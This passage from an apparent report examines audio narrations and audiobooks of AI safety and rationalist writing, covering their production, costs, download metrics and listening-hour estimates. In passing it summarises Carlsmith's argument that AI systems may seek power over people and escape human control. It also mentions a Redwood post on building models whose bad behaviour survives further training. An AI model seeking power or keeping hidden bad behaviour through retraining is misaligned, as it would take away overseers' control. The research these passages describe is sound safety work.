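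The feed has added only two items since August 2022, both in 2024 and both under two minutes long. The first advertised Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*. The second was a synthetic-voice reading of the abstract of his paper "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host". Its episode notes have "A-eye" for "AI", apparently to help the software pronounce it.

### An equation in 65 seconds

One of the Radio Bostrom episodes is a 38-minute reading of "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", a paper from 2003. Bostrom considers civilisations that might become advanced enough to simulate their own ancestors in detail. He then calculates what fraction of all people with human-like experiences would be living in simulations. In simplified form, the equation is:

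$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P N}{f_P N + 1}$$

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations that reach the advanced stage, and N is the average number of simulations those civilisations run. If one civilisation in a hundred reaches that stage and each of these runs 10,000 simulations, f_P times N is 100, so the fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. It is small only if almost no civilisations reach that stage or those that do run very few simulations.

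The section containing this equation lasts 65 seconds in the recording. A listener can't look back at the definition of a symbol as a reader can, so they have to remember it or rewind. But Bostrom also states the result in words in the abstract, which comes at the start of the episode. He says that at least one of three things is true: humanity will probably die out before reaching the advanced stage, advanced civilisations almost never run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. A listener who misses the algebra can still follow the argument, although they have to take the step from the equation to the conclusion on trust.

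The recording ends with the acknowledgements and has no chapter for references. Other episodes in the series treat the parts of a paper that aren't ordinary prose as follows:

| Part of the paper | Treatment in the recording |
|---|---|
| List of references in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" | A nine-second chapter |
| Table of types of harmful information in "Information Hazards" | Its own chapter, lasting two and a quarter minutes |
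| First figure in "The Reversal Test" | Its own chapter, lasting 99 seconds |
| Inserted material in a paper on embryo selection | Three chapters marked "(Text Resumes)", so that listeners can skip ahead |

Nine seconds is presumably just enough to say where the references are. Leaving out the full list is sensible, because few listeners want to hear several minutes of journal titles, but a listener who doubts a claim has to open the paper to check its source.

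### One report at several lengths

Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was an obvious candidate for narration because it was long and important to the field. BlueDot Impact's episode notes include its abstract, which sets out six claims: by 2070, it will be possible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; there will be strong incentives to build them; safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people; this problem will grow until humanity has lost control; and that loss will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each claim and estimated a chance of about 5% that all six are true. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

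The narration of Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made by Walker and TYPE III AUDIO, lasts more than three hours. Its 55 chapters follow the report's numbered headings, down to "4.3.1.1 Problems with proxies". One chapter covers an image about the expected value of deploying an AI system. The 53rd is called "Marker 53", probably a default label that nobody renamed. The chapters let listeners return to a particular claim, which matters in an argument where one doubtful step changes the final probability.

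A reader commented on Carlsmith's announcement of the recording, *Human-narrated audio version of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, that the report was one of their favourites, although they had never been able to read it all. They have great difficulty taking in visual information and had learned about its contents second-hand from podcasts. This is a very clear case of additional listening. BlueDot put the same recording in its course feed, so it served two audiences.

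Carlsmith edited the report to less than half its length for an academic book, and that version has a human narration too. Rohin Shah had already summarised the argument from a draft in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), and Robert Miles recorded that issue as a podcast.

The newsletter episode is a narration of Shah's summary, not of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith decided what to cut from his own shorter version, but Shah decided for the newsletter, so a listener who disagrees with a step can't tell whether Carlsmith had an answer that Shah left out. Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", about technologies that could destroy civilisation, also exists in a long and a short version. The narration of the full paper takes two and a half hours, and that of the magazine essay he adapted from it with Matthew van der Merwe takes 23 minutes.

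The podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours includes both kinds of audio. One episode is a human narration of its article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* by Zershaaneh Qureshi. In another, Rob Wiblin spends 21 minutes summarising two documents about Claude Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. One is a 244-page account of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the other is a 59-page update on its risks. Reading all 303 pages aloud would take roughly ten hours, assuming 300 words a page, and few people would listen to the end. Wiblin's summary is much more useful to most people, but they have to rely on his judgement about what to include.

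### Feeds that don't wait for votes

By 2026 several research groups had podcast feeds for their own writing. Redwood Research's feed had 110 episodes, with about two new ones a week, according to *Redwood Research Blog*, its entry in Rephonic's podcast database. Between 11 May and 10 June, Redwood Research released eight episodes, about two hours of audio in total, each on the same day as the post it narrated.

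Redwood's own feed helps it more with specialised posts, because popular ones reach the forum feeds about as quickly. For example, a post on how to build AI models whose bad behaviour survives further training is useful to people who test safety methods, but it might never get 125 karma on LessWrong.

Most of these episodes are readings of blog posts, even when the research is in a paper. In June, Redwood Research released a ten-minute reading of a post about how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning. The post linked to the full paper. Reading the post is usually a good compromise, because the researchers have already chosen the main results and explained them in prose. But the episode can still be long. A January post on questions that require several steps of reasoning came with appendices, and the narration included eight minutes describing the dataset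 but omitted seven footnotes, according to Redwood's episode notes.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter is for people with no technical background, many of whom probably aren't active on LessWrong. TYPE III AUDIO, which sells podcasts, advertises them as a better way to reach such readers than email, arguing that it is better to appear on a podcast app's "New episodes" screen than in an inbox's "Promotions" tab. Newsletters do often end up in that tab.

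The Center for AI Safety uses synthetic narration for its *AI Safety Newsletter*. The last two headings in the February 2026 episode were "Discussion about this post" and "Ready for more?", which are parts of the web page that the software should have left out. The same issue reported that AI had solved open mathematics problems, but it showed one of the problems as an image, so that problem's exact wording was in the episode notes. By June, the two headings no longer appeared in the outline in the center's feed. The center has a second narrated feed, AI Frontiers, for articles by outside experts.

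Some groups that narrate their research also publish interviews. Epoch AI has one feed for narrations and another, *Epoch After Hours*, for conversations. Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress, puts both in *ForeCast*. A combined feed lets people who subscribed for the interviews discover the research, but some of them may not want to hear a paper.

All these feeds let an organisation publish whatever it likes, so a listener loses the filter that forum votes provide. In its first three months, TYPE III AUDIO worried that if it marketed one client's narrations well, people might listen to them when something much better for them was available elsewhere. In response, it planned a website, TYPE III LIBRARY, to recommend narrations from many sources, with playlists chosen by experts and listeners. It built an early version, but after a year Hartree saw no strong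 evidence that people wanted it.

A smaller version of the idea appeared in 2026, when the producer of LessWrong's narration podcasts made a separate feed of investigations and commentary about the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He listed the feed in *Narration podcasts for newsletters by Redwood Epoch Zvi*. Listeners who wanted to understand the incident could subscribe to that feed instead of searching through all the others.

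## Audiobooks, from online serials to published books

A narrated forum post usually lasts ten or twenty minutes, but the audiobooks in this field run from about five to 90 hours. Fans recorded some from Eliezer Yudkowsky's online writing and gave them away. Others are commercial, and the publisher that holds the audio rights hires the reader, sets the price and can stop anyone else from releasing a recording.

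### A Harry Potter novel read by fans

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a long novel that Yudkowsky published online a chapter at a time. In his version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry tries to understand magic by experiment. Many chapters are named after ideas from psychology and statistics, such as "The Planning Fallacy" and "Bayes's Theorem". The novel has little to do with AI, but it teaches much the same habits of thought as Yudkowsky's essays.

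Eneasz Brodski made the first audiobook as a podcast. He announced it on LessWrong in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality podcast*, offering a chapter every Wednesday to people who wanted to read the novel but didn't have time. One commenter liked audio because they often finished a book sooner by listening. They read faster than a narrator speaks, but kept putting books down for a blog or a forum.

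The complete recording lasts 67 hours and is free to download from HPMOR Podcast's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. More than 100 people helped, and the site has separate credits for voices and sound effects. Brodski still voiced many of the minor characters himself. In HPMOR Podcast's *(7a) Production Notes*, he explained that he had trouble keeping them distinct in his mind, so he exaggerated their voices. For Ron Weasley, he imitated Keanu Reeves as the surfer in *Point Break*, often saying "Woah!" first to get into the voice. He admitted he probably did this mainly because it was fun. He later replaced some of the weaker episodes with new recordings, and keeps the old ones in an archive with a warning that they are bad.

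Jack Voraces, a professional audiobook narrator, made a second free version. He read each chapter live on Monday evenings on Discord, a chat service, and released the last chapter in March 2024. His version is about 90 hours long, according to *Jack Voraces*, his profile on the site of the audiobook publisher Podium Entertainment. His feed shows three million downloads for 137 episodes.

Someone who downloads the whole feed counts 137 times, so three million downloads could come from far fewer people. The average is about 22,000 per episode, roughly 45 times what Radio Bostrom's episodes averaged in their first four months, although Voraces has had much longer to collect downloads. He was already known for narrating popular web serials, and he recommends the novel to people who enjoyed one of them, *Mother of Learning*. Some of his listeners probably came for the narrator or the genre and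 had never heard of LessWrong.

Neither recording could easily have been a commercial product. Yudkowsky gave Voraces permission but couldn't license J. K. Rowling's characters. Voraces's episode notes credit all rights to Rowling, and he wrote that he didn't intend to make money from the podcast.

Fans have since started using synthetic voices. Voraces began reading *Significant Digits*, another author's sequel to the novel, in June 2024 and had reached the third chapter by December. Askwho, who makes the multi-voice podcast of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, produced a synthetic reading of the same sequel, Deebus's *Significant Digits Audiobook*. Brodski, who read the original novel, provided the voice that the software imitates.

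Askwho also made the *Project Lawful Audiobook*, a recording of a later serial that Yudkowsky co-wrote, with a full cast of ElevenLabs voices. The written serial shows a picture of a face beside each character's lines, and the same character can have several faces. Narration usually has to compensate for missing visuals, but leaving them out helped one listener, who had found the multiple faces so confusing that they couldn't read the text at all. They could easily follow the audiobook, which gives each character one voice.

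### The price of a synthetic version

In 2023 a LessWrong reader asked if anyone had tried to narrate *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* with AI. Several of the reader's friends had been put off the existing audiobook by its narration. The reader mostly agreed, but found it better at 1.5x speed. TYPE III AUDIO replied that it estimated ElevenLabs would cost $800 to $1,000.

The company counts five characters to a word, so the novel's 4.4 million characters make 880,000 words, or about 98 hours of audio at 9,000 words an hour. ElevenLabs then cost about $10 per hour of audio, which would make the total $980. At its price of $180 per million characters, the total would be $792. The top and bottom of the estimate probably come from these two ways of calculating the same cost.

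The lower figure is better. Brodski's recording lasts 67 hours and Voraces's about 90, so 98 hours is too long. Askwho's recording of Mowshowitz's hundredth AI post covers about 56,000 characters an hour, and at that speed the novel would take 79 hours. The mistake doesn't affect the bill, because ElevenLabs charged by the character, not by the hour.

These are also 2023 prices. By 2026, Askwho's own service would have charged under $200 for 79 hours at its cheapest rate.

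A person would still have to check the result for errors, find a spelling that produces the right sound for each mispronounced word, and generate the passage again. Speech software infers the pronunciation of an unfamiliar word from its spelling and the words around it, so it may mispronounce the word or pronounce it differently in the next chapter. The novel is full of spells, technical terms and invented names, such as that of its hero, Harry Potter-Evans-Verres. TYPE III AUDIO had found ElevenLabs a little unpredictable with specialist vocabulary.

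This work would cost more than the speech. At TYPE III AUDIO's staff rates of $30 to $50 an hour, listening once to all 79 hours would cost about $2,400 to $3,900, not counting corrections. Listening at double speed would halve that. A version with a different voice for each character would need much more work, because someone would have to assign every line of dialogue to a speaker. Fans have done this kind of work for free on other books, but a company would have to pay for it and couldn't sell the result.

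### Three attempts at the Sequences

Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning raise no such problem with rights. Castify had sold recordings of individual sequences since 2012, and later recorded the whole book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. George Thomas's reading runs a little over 51 hours, according to Castify's announcement, *Audio version of Rationality*. Castify left out five essays in the second volume because they contained too much mathematics to make good listening, and referred listeners to the pay-what-you-want e-book.

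Several commenters wanted the recording on Audible. They found its app easier to use than a podcast player, and one expected its recommendations to bring in a lot of new listeners. Instead of waiting, another commenter had played the e-book through a text-to-speech app and got used to the voice "in no time".

Audible released a 49-hour, 40-minute edition of *Rationality* in November 2017, with Thomas, Robert DeRoeck and Aaron Silverbook credited as readers. Perrin Walker called the audiobook "a pretty staggering achievement" in the 2024 list he posted as Solenoid. A customer who liked the content thought some chapters needed re-recording. A company has little reason to pay for repairs to an audiobook that sells slowly, whereas Brodski could replace a weak chapter in his free time.

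Two volunteers, Walter and James, made their own podcast of the book and gave it up in 2022. They told listeners in *Rationality* that they had always known the community leaned towards American libertarianism, but that its antagonism to certain other movements had reached a tipping point. Volunteer recordings depend on the readers continuing to like the material, which is hard to sustain for 50 hours.

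### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky's best-known book on AI is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a commercial book written with Nate Soares, the president of the research institute MIRI. They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and call for a halt to the race to build one. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as concise, at about 60,000 words, and meant for a broad audience. He also noted that, unlike most of their writing, it had a professional publisher.

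Hachette Audio released the American audiobook of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, the same day as the print edition. The actor Rafe Beckley reads it in six hours and 19 minutes, or about 9,500 words an hour. The download had a list price of $24.99, against $30 for the hardcover and $14.99 for the e-book. Penguin Audio published the British edition at £14.

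AudioFile's reviewer thought that Beckley's "calm, determined narration" worked as a counterpoint to the alarming message of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The reviewer thought the proposed remedies were unlikely to happen, but found the book convincing and often entertaining. Customers liked the narration too. A British customer praised a "great voice performance", and an American said the narrator helped make the early chapters funny. Most complaints were about the argument. Four days after the release, one customer objected that the book was speculation without data and that its solutions were impractical.

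Other AI risk books for a general audience are about twice as long:

| Book | Reader | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom | Napoleon Ryan | About 14 hours |
| *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell | Raphael Corkhill | About 11½ hours |
| *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian | The author | About 13½ hours |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares | Rafe Beckley | 6 hours 19 minutes |

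Russell is a computer scientist who wants AI systems to remain uncertain about what people want. Christian, a science writer, describes how machine-learning systems go wrong and how researchers try to fix them. He is the only one of these authors who reads his own book. Walker thought authors' readings were very popular, but they are difficult to arrange when a book has two authors, and publishers may reasonably prefer an actor for a book as long as Bostrom's, which takes fourteen hours to read aloud. A calm outside narrator may even have helped *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the title is already alarming.

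### Ratings, bestseller lists and sales

Audible showed 665 ratings for the book by the end of December 2025 and 1,013 on 30 May 2026. The audiobook gained about six ratings a day in its first three and a half months and a little over two a day in the next five. Interest had fallen, as it does for nearly every new book, but people were still finishing and rating the audiobook eight months after publication.

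Ratings don't measure sales, because most listeners presumably never leave one and people can get the audiobook free with a trial membership. If one listener in ten leaves a rating, 1,013 ratings mean about 10,000 listeners, and if one in fifty does, they mean about 50,000. Outsiders don't know the true ratio, though Audible must. The count also depends on the national store, and the Canadian one showed only 23 ratings for Yudkowsky and Soares's audiobook.

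After its launch, the book was seventh on the New York Times list for print and e-book nonfiction and eighth on its hardcover list, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Neither list includes audiobooks, so these rankings don't measure audiobook sales.

Print sales look more modest in the figures from BookScan, a service that collects sales from bookshops and distributors. The book was not among the ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers for its launch week in Publishers Weekly (2025). Nor was it in the top 25 the following week, when the 25th book sold 3,694 copies (Publishers Weekly, *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction*, 2025), so it probably sold fewer hardcovers than that, at least in the shops BookScan covers. MIRI said in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the book would bring it no net income, but gave no breakdown by format. There seems to be no public figure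 for how many of the book's sales were audio.

### Whether audiobooks find new listeners

The best evidence that audiobooks reach people outside the forums is a long customer review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Audible's American site. The reviewer had seen warnings about AI in the press for years, finished the audiobook in a day, and came away convinced that the title wasn't exaggerated. They planned to look for counter-arguments from other experts and, if they found no good ones, to ask policymakers for regulation. They also described Yudkowsky and Soares as experts who "helped found modern AI", which suggests they weren't a regular LessWrong reader, since Yudkowsky is known there for warning about AI, not for building it.

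This is only one review, and people who have just changed their minds are more likely than most to write one. But the forum feeds have no comparable review. Nearly everyone who comments on those feeds already knows the site, and many are asking for a better way to listen to posts they meant to read.

Being on Audible is not enough to attract listeners, though. In the same two copies of Audible's listings, from December and May, Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* went from 189 ratings to 190, eight years after its release. His *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about why institutions get stuck in bad habits, had no ratings on either date. Audible had been selling it since July 2025, in a five-hour reading by Robert Miles, who also recorded the Alignment Newsletter. The commenters who expected Audible's recommendations to bring the Sequences a wide audience were too optimistic, and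 even the publicity for Yudkowsky's new book seems to have barely helped his old ones.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a trade publisher, celebrity endorsements and a long publicity campaign, and MIRI counted millions of views for the authors' interviews and appearances. Most listeners probably found the audiobook through that campaign, but the audiobook is still useful as a convenient way to hear the full argument. For example, someone who has watched a ten-minute interview can listen to the whole case on a six-hour drive.

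It is much harder to tell how many of those listeners would otherwise have bought the hardcover, or how many already subscribed to a LessWrong feed. A survey of the audiobook's buyers could cover both questions, along with whether they finished it. Voraces's Harry Potter recordings have been downloaded three million times, by far the largest audience figure for any of these audiobooks. But the novel has hardly any AI in it, and nobody has counted how many of its listeners went on to read or hear anything about AI safety.

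## How much people listen, and what the figures show

In 2021, Nonlinear used an invented example to argue that narration would multiply the value of research. A researcher spends 100 hours on a report that is relevant to 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the effective altruism movement, and each of those 1,000 who reads it does $1,000 worth of good as a result. The report gets 500 views on the EA Forum, and a fifth of those viewers read all of it. These 100 readers produce $100,000 of good, or $1,000 for each hour of research.

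The researcher then spends one more hour posting links on Facebook and gains 100 more readers. Another 100 people listen to the report while commuting, because software has turned it into a podcast episode. The total value rises to $300,000 for 101 hours of work, so each hour is worth nearly three times as much as before. The links and the audio each account for half of the gain, but the audio took none of the researcher's time.

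Nonlinear assumed that all 100 commuters were among the 1,000 relevant people, although a random 100 members of the movement would include only ten. People who finish a long report have probably picked it because it concerns them, whereas a podcast app plays whatever comes next. Nonlinear also assumed that the commuters would listen to the end, would take in as much as readers do, and wouldn't otherwise have read the report.

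The $1,000 matters much less, because an episode cost Nonlinear about $1, and one extra listener who did a few dollars' worth of good would cover that. But the $1 paid only for the speech. Somebody also has to build the software, fix it when it breaks and find the listeners. Nonlinear had also made up the number of listeners.

Nonlinear had some real examples of audio changing what people do. Many people had become more involved in effective altruism by listening to every episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, and others had started with the audiobook of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. But those are interviews and a novel, so they are weak evidence about the audience for a research report.

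### Turning downloads into listening hours

A podcast's publisher usually can't tell whether anyone has played an episode. When an app fetches the audio file, the server logs the request, and the publisher counts these requests as downloads. Some apps fetch new episodes automatically, and the listener may never play them. Streaming usually means playing the file while it downloads. Server logs don't distinguish this from downloading the file to play later, according to IAB Tech Lab's *IAB Podcast Measurement Technical Guidelines* (2017), from a standards body for online advertising.

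Publishers also have to filter the log before they count. IAB Tech Lab recommends removing requests from bots, ignoring a two-byte test request that Apple's app sends before each download, and counting repeat requests from one listener on the same day only once. Some web pages load the start of a file before anyone presses play, and a publisher can exclude these requests by counting only those for at least a minute of audio.

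The cleaned figure is still an upper limit on plays. In Triton Digital's *Podcast Metrics Explained*, "downloaded hours" means the total listening time if people had played everything they downloaded. Only the app has data on what they actually played, according to OP3's *Listen Time Calculation*.

TYPE III AUDIO therefore had to guess. In its first three months, its 52 narrations had more than 40,000 downloads. The company assumed that an episode lasted half an hour on average and that people played half of the downloaded episodes in full:

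$$40{,}000 \times 0.5 \text{ hours} \times 0.5 = 10{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

It called the second assumption "pretty uncertain", and in September 2023 it cut the estimate to 5,000 hours. If the average length was still half an hour, people were hearing a quarter of the audio they downloaded. The 52 narrations averaged 36 minutes, which would lower the fraction to about a fifth.

It is believable that people hear a quarter of the audio they download. BeyondWords, which sells automated narration to publishers, found that people who press play hear 59% of a recording on average. If listeners never play half of their downloads and hear 59% of the rest, they hear about 30% of the total. The BeyondWords recordings averaged just over six minutes, and people presumably hear a smaller share of a 36-minute one.

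The download counts may also have been too high. Werdmuller (2024), in *The incredible shrinking podcast industry*, wrote that a quirk of Apple Podcasts and other apps had inflated the industry's numbers, and that this became clear after Apple updated its app in September 2023. TYPE III AUDIO's first year ended that month, so nearly all its downloads came before the update. The company had better data on web page listeners, because its own player records their listening in detail. Its totals probably combine measurements and guesses.

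Estimates of listening time based on episode length can be too high because some people speed up playback. A 60-minute episode played at double speed is counted as an hour but takes 30 minutes. Nonlinear wrote its launch post partly for people who listen at two or three times normal speed.

### Who listened in TYPE III AUDIO's first year

TYPE III AUDIO estimated that people listened to its narrations for about 26,000 hours between October 2022 and September 2023. This seems to be the only annual total that any narration project in the field has published.

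| Client | What the company narrated | Listening hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | A career guide and about five articles | 15,000 | 58% |
| LessWrong | About 30 curated posts by a person, new posts from July by software | 5,500 | 21% |
| EA Forum | About 30 curated posts by a person, new posts from June and about 1,000 older ones by software | 3,000 | 12% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | About 80 course readings | 2,000 | 8% |
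| Everyone else | Newsletters, Joe Carlsmith's report and other work | About 500 | 2% |

The last row is the remainder, and the shares come from rounded hours, so they differ slightly from the company's own.

More than half of the listening was to material from 80,000 Hours, mostly a general guide to choosing a career. Without that client, the total falls to about 11,000 hours. Many of the forum posts were also about subjects other than AI safety, so people spent far less time on AI safety writing than the reported total. That time can't be estimated more closely from the published numbers.

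The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement, gave the company $300,000. Clients paid about $50,000. The company spent roughly $320,000, including $290,000 on salaries, which comes to about $12 per listening hour. Its staff worked 4,400 hours, so each hour of work led to about six hours of listening. (The company said five.)

It had aimed for $1 to $20 per listening hour, so it was satisfied with $12. But it also reported that many projects in effective altruism would pay $1 to $10 for an additional hour of people's attention, and $10 to $20 only for the most valuable content. By that standard, $12 was a good price only if most of the listening was to the most valuable content. The course readings, which Peter Hartree thought were the most valuable per hour, made up only 8% of the total.

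The company could reasonably argue that people would keep using the recordings. It expected another 28,000 hours of listening by October 2024 without further work. If that happened, the same $320,000 would have paid for 54,000 hours, at just under $6 each. The $12 figure also excludes the value of the company's software, web player and planned listening library, though at least the software was still useful.

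On the other hand, Hartree paid himself about $48,000, less than half the salary he had suggested in the grant application, and nothing for overtime. A company with a normally paid chief executive would have spent more. Clients paid only about $2 of the $12, so the grant paid for most of what they received.

### Why human narration had nearly forty times the audience

Software produced about four-fifths of the company's audio that year but only around a tenth of the listening. Dividing one by the other gives a huge gap:

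| | Human narration | Synthetic narration |
|---|---|---|
| Hours produced | 119 | About 500 |
| Listening hours | About 23,400 | About 2,600 |
| Listening hours per hour produced | 197 | 5 |

Human narrations had been coming out since October 2022, while the synthetic service started in June 2023 and reached LessWrong in July. The older recordings had many more months to find listeners, so the figures don't show that people prefer human voices.

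The listening total for human narration also includes everything on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which already had a large audience. Without that client's 15,000 hours, the total is 8,400. Even when divided by all 119 hours of human narration, including the recordings for 80,000 Hours, this comes to 71 hours of listening per hour produced, about fourteen times the synthetic figure. The podcast therefore explains much of the gap but not all of it.

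The two kinds of narration also covered different writing. Perrin Walker mostly read texts chosen by an editor or a course, while the software read every new forum post, including many that few people would want to read or hear. A fair test would give listeners human and synthetic readings of the same posts.

The closest thing to such a test is a remark by TYPE III AUDIO in August 2023 that synthetic narrations of EA Forum posts had a similar completion rate to human ones. But the completion rate covers only people who start listening, so it excludes anyone who dislikes the voice and skips the episode, as Timeroutes did on LessWrong.

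In the same announcement, the company put the cost of human narration at $500 per finished hour. At that price, 119 hours would have cost about $60,000, or roughly $2.50 for each hour of listening. The synthetic system cost about $150,000 to develop and run that year, or $58 per listening hour. That is surprisingly more than twenty times as much as human narration, mainly because the company had to pay developers $90 an hour before anyone could listen.

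That comparison changes quickly once the software exists. Generating the speech for another hour of narration costs about a dollar, which is 20 cents per hour heard at five listening hours per hour produced. Synthetic narration is a good investment if people use the system for years, but not if they lose interest after a few months.

Listening figures from the first months of narration on the EA Forum are inconclusive. People listened for roughly 400 hours in June 2023 and 300 in July. The podcast feeds had "several hundred" subscribers. If there were 500 and they did all the listening, they averaged 48 minutes each in June and 36 in July. Listening may have dropped because the novelty wore off or because it was summer.

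### Recordings were easier to make than audiences

Nonlinear treated the shortage of audio as the main problem. It wanted people to be able to hear over 80% of the effective altruist writing that interested them, when less than 1% was available as audio. TYPE III AUDIO started with similar ambitions. In *Hello listeners*, it promised thousands of hours of synthetic narration in its first year.

A year later, the company had concluded that its main bottleneck was getting the narrations to listeners. One subscriber to the Nonlinear Library had already described part of the problem, saying that the more episodes there were in their podcast feed, the less likely they were to listen to any of them, because it was harder to find the ones they really wanted.

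TYPE III AUDIO's main solution was to work for organisations that already had large audiences. This worked for 80,000 Hours, but it also makes the benefit harder to judge, because visitors to a popular website are the people most likely to have already read its guide.

The company's other idea was to build its own audience through its recommendation website, TYPE III LIBRARY. Staff drafted about a dozen playlists, ran several user tests and made about 50 hours of synthetic narration for the site, including the best writing of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Hartree was unsure whether to invest more in it, and planned to spend only a fifth of his time on the company for the rest of 2023 while he looked at other opportunities.

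### Hardly any figures since 2023

People listened to TYPE III AUDIO's narrations for about 4,000 hours in September 2023, nearly twice the monthly average for the company's first year. The company forecast that its synthetic system would generate between 20,000 and 200,000 listening hours over the next two years, for as little as $10,000 to $30,000 of further investment. It doesn't seem to have published the result.

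Listening was unlikely to fall below the forecast range of 830 to 8,300 hours a month. The synthetic narrations had averaged about 650 hours a month in their first four months, before some of the LessWrong audience had found them. The top of the range would have been harder to reach, since it was more than double the September total for all the company's work, including the career guide.

LessWrong's smaller feed carried about 11 hours of audio in a month of summer 2025. If each subscriber heard a quarter of that, or 2.75 hours, it would take about 300 subscribers to reach the bottom of the forecast and about 3,000 to reach the top. The company probably reached the lower number, since it also had the EA Forum and several newsletters, but this is an inference from the size of the task, not from listening data.

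The company was still narrating posts for the zvi feed in October 2026, a year after the forecast period ended. Its clients evidently think the service is worth keeping. They must have some idea of how many people use it, since a podcast's publisher can at least see the download numbers.

Publishing those numbers would be easy. OP3 is a free service that gives a podcast a public page of download statistics if the publisher adds a short prefix to the addresses of its audio files. The forum feeds appear to have no such page. OP3 can also estimate listening time from eight apps that let listeners send podcasters a small payment for every minute they play, but only a minority of listeners would send payments, and the publisher has to set it up.

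Commercial directories don't supply the missing listener figures. Rephonic charges for its audience estimates. In the first half of 2026, its free page for LessWrong's smaller feed showed 81 ratings, averaging 4.6 out of 5. That feed was 96th in Apple's British technology chart on one day in February, and LessWrong's larger feed had reached 116th in Sweden and 182nd in Canada. These positions suggest a real audience outside the US, but Apple only ranks podcasts against one another and doesn't publish how many people listen to each.

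The Nonlinear Library left even less information about its audience. Its closing notice, reproduced on Pod Engine's *The Nonlinear Library*, mentioned "a ton of passive impact" but gave no listener numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the episodes made.

Surveys would be a better source than downloads, because respondents can say what they would have done otherwise. The EA Forum's team received 609 valid responses to a survey in August 2023, shortly after synthetic narration began. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Sarah, 2024) includes many of the results but none about audio, though Sarah notes that the post omits some of the data. The forum had about 4,500 logged-in users a month, according to the post, so several hundred podcast subscribers would be roughly a tenth of that number if they were all forum users.

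The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, invited people to take an updated survey in *Take the 2024 EA Forum user survey* (2024), but it doesn't seem to have published the results. LessWrong's team could also use the site's community census to ask members whether they listen to narrations and what they do less of as a result, since the organiser includes questions from the team, according to the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025).

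### Extra listening or a different way to read

TYPE III AUDIO's price range was for *additional* hours of attention, but its $12 figure covers all listening. If half of those hours went to posts people would otherwise have read, each additional hour would cost about $24. The cost passes $20, the top of the range, once more than two-fifths of the listening replaces reading. If people do listen for the expected 28,000 further hours, that share could reach about 70% before the cost passed $20.

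The Nonlinear subscriber who estimated another 10 to 20 hours a week is the best evidence for extra listening, because that person was giving up "more vapid" listening, not reading. Another user of the library noticed that they were consuming more from both LessWrong and the effective altruist sites. Several other comments were more tentative. One person only expected to become more engaged, and another was excited to have *started* about 20 episodes.

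At the enthusiast's estimate of 10 to 20 hours a week, four to seven such people would account for all 300 hours of EA Forum listening in July 2023. TYPE III AUDIO mentioned "existing hardcore listeners" in *EA Forum audio*, so there were probably others like the enthusiast. If a few such people produce much of the total, listening hours are a poor guide to how many people a narration reaches. This matters for Nonlinear's original argument, which depended on reaching another 100 people rather than on one person hearing 100 more reports.

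Other listeners had mostly changed how they got the same material. A commenter who welcomed the EA Forum pilot under TYPE III AUDIO's announcement already used two text-to-speech apps for articles because listening helped them stay focused. A LessWrong reader preferred hearing nonfiction to reading it and already listened to "a ton" of synthetic speech. BrianTan, who had his phone's assistant read articles aloud, expected to keep doing that and to use the Nonlinear Library mainly offline. Official narration could save these people time and spare them some errors, but it probably added fewer hours of listening than its player recorded.

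Some people wanted to visit a post's page after listening to it. One commuter wanted links in the Nonlinear Library's episodes so they could reread posts, save them and look at the comments. Another wanted to check the comments after about half of the articles they heard. Audio may therefore bring readers to a post as well as take them away. LessWrong could count some of the readers who arrive this way, because the links in the zvi feed's episode notes contain tracking tags that identify visitors from the podcast.

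The case for additional use is strongest for people who find reading difficult. When LessWrong introduced synthetic narration, an author was pleased that a dyslexic friend might be able to hear their writing. The person who had never managed to read all of Carlsmith's report would also have gone without the full report if it hadn't been narrated. The LessWrong reader with failing eyesight already did much of their reading by ear, so they gained a version with fewer of the usual faults rather than access to something completely new. Average cost per hour is a bad way to value these benefits, because one narration that lets someone follow a field they would otherwise be shut out of may be worth much more than twenty that are only a convenience to someone else.

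Some LessWrong listeners stopped playing episodes after the change to a synthetic voice in July 2023. The company didn't report how many left. The monthly total can rise even as people leave, if new listeners or new posts make up the difference.

The comments don't show how common each of these habits is. People who find a feed useful are more likely to comment than people who try it and forget about it. Nearly all the comments also come from the forums, so they leave out people who found the podcast in an app and never visited the website. Those listeners would be the clearest case of a new audience. Sarah reported that many respondents to the EA Forum's 2023 survey treated the forum as entertainment, often in place of social media or casual reading and listening. This makes the "vapid listening" story more plausible, but the respondents were describing the whole forum, not its audio.

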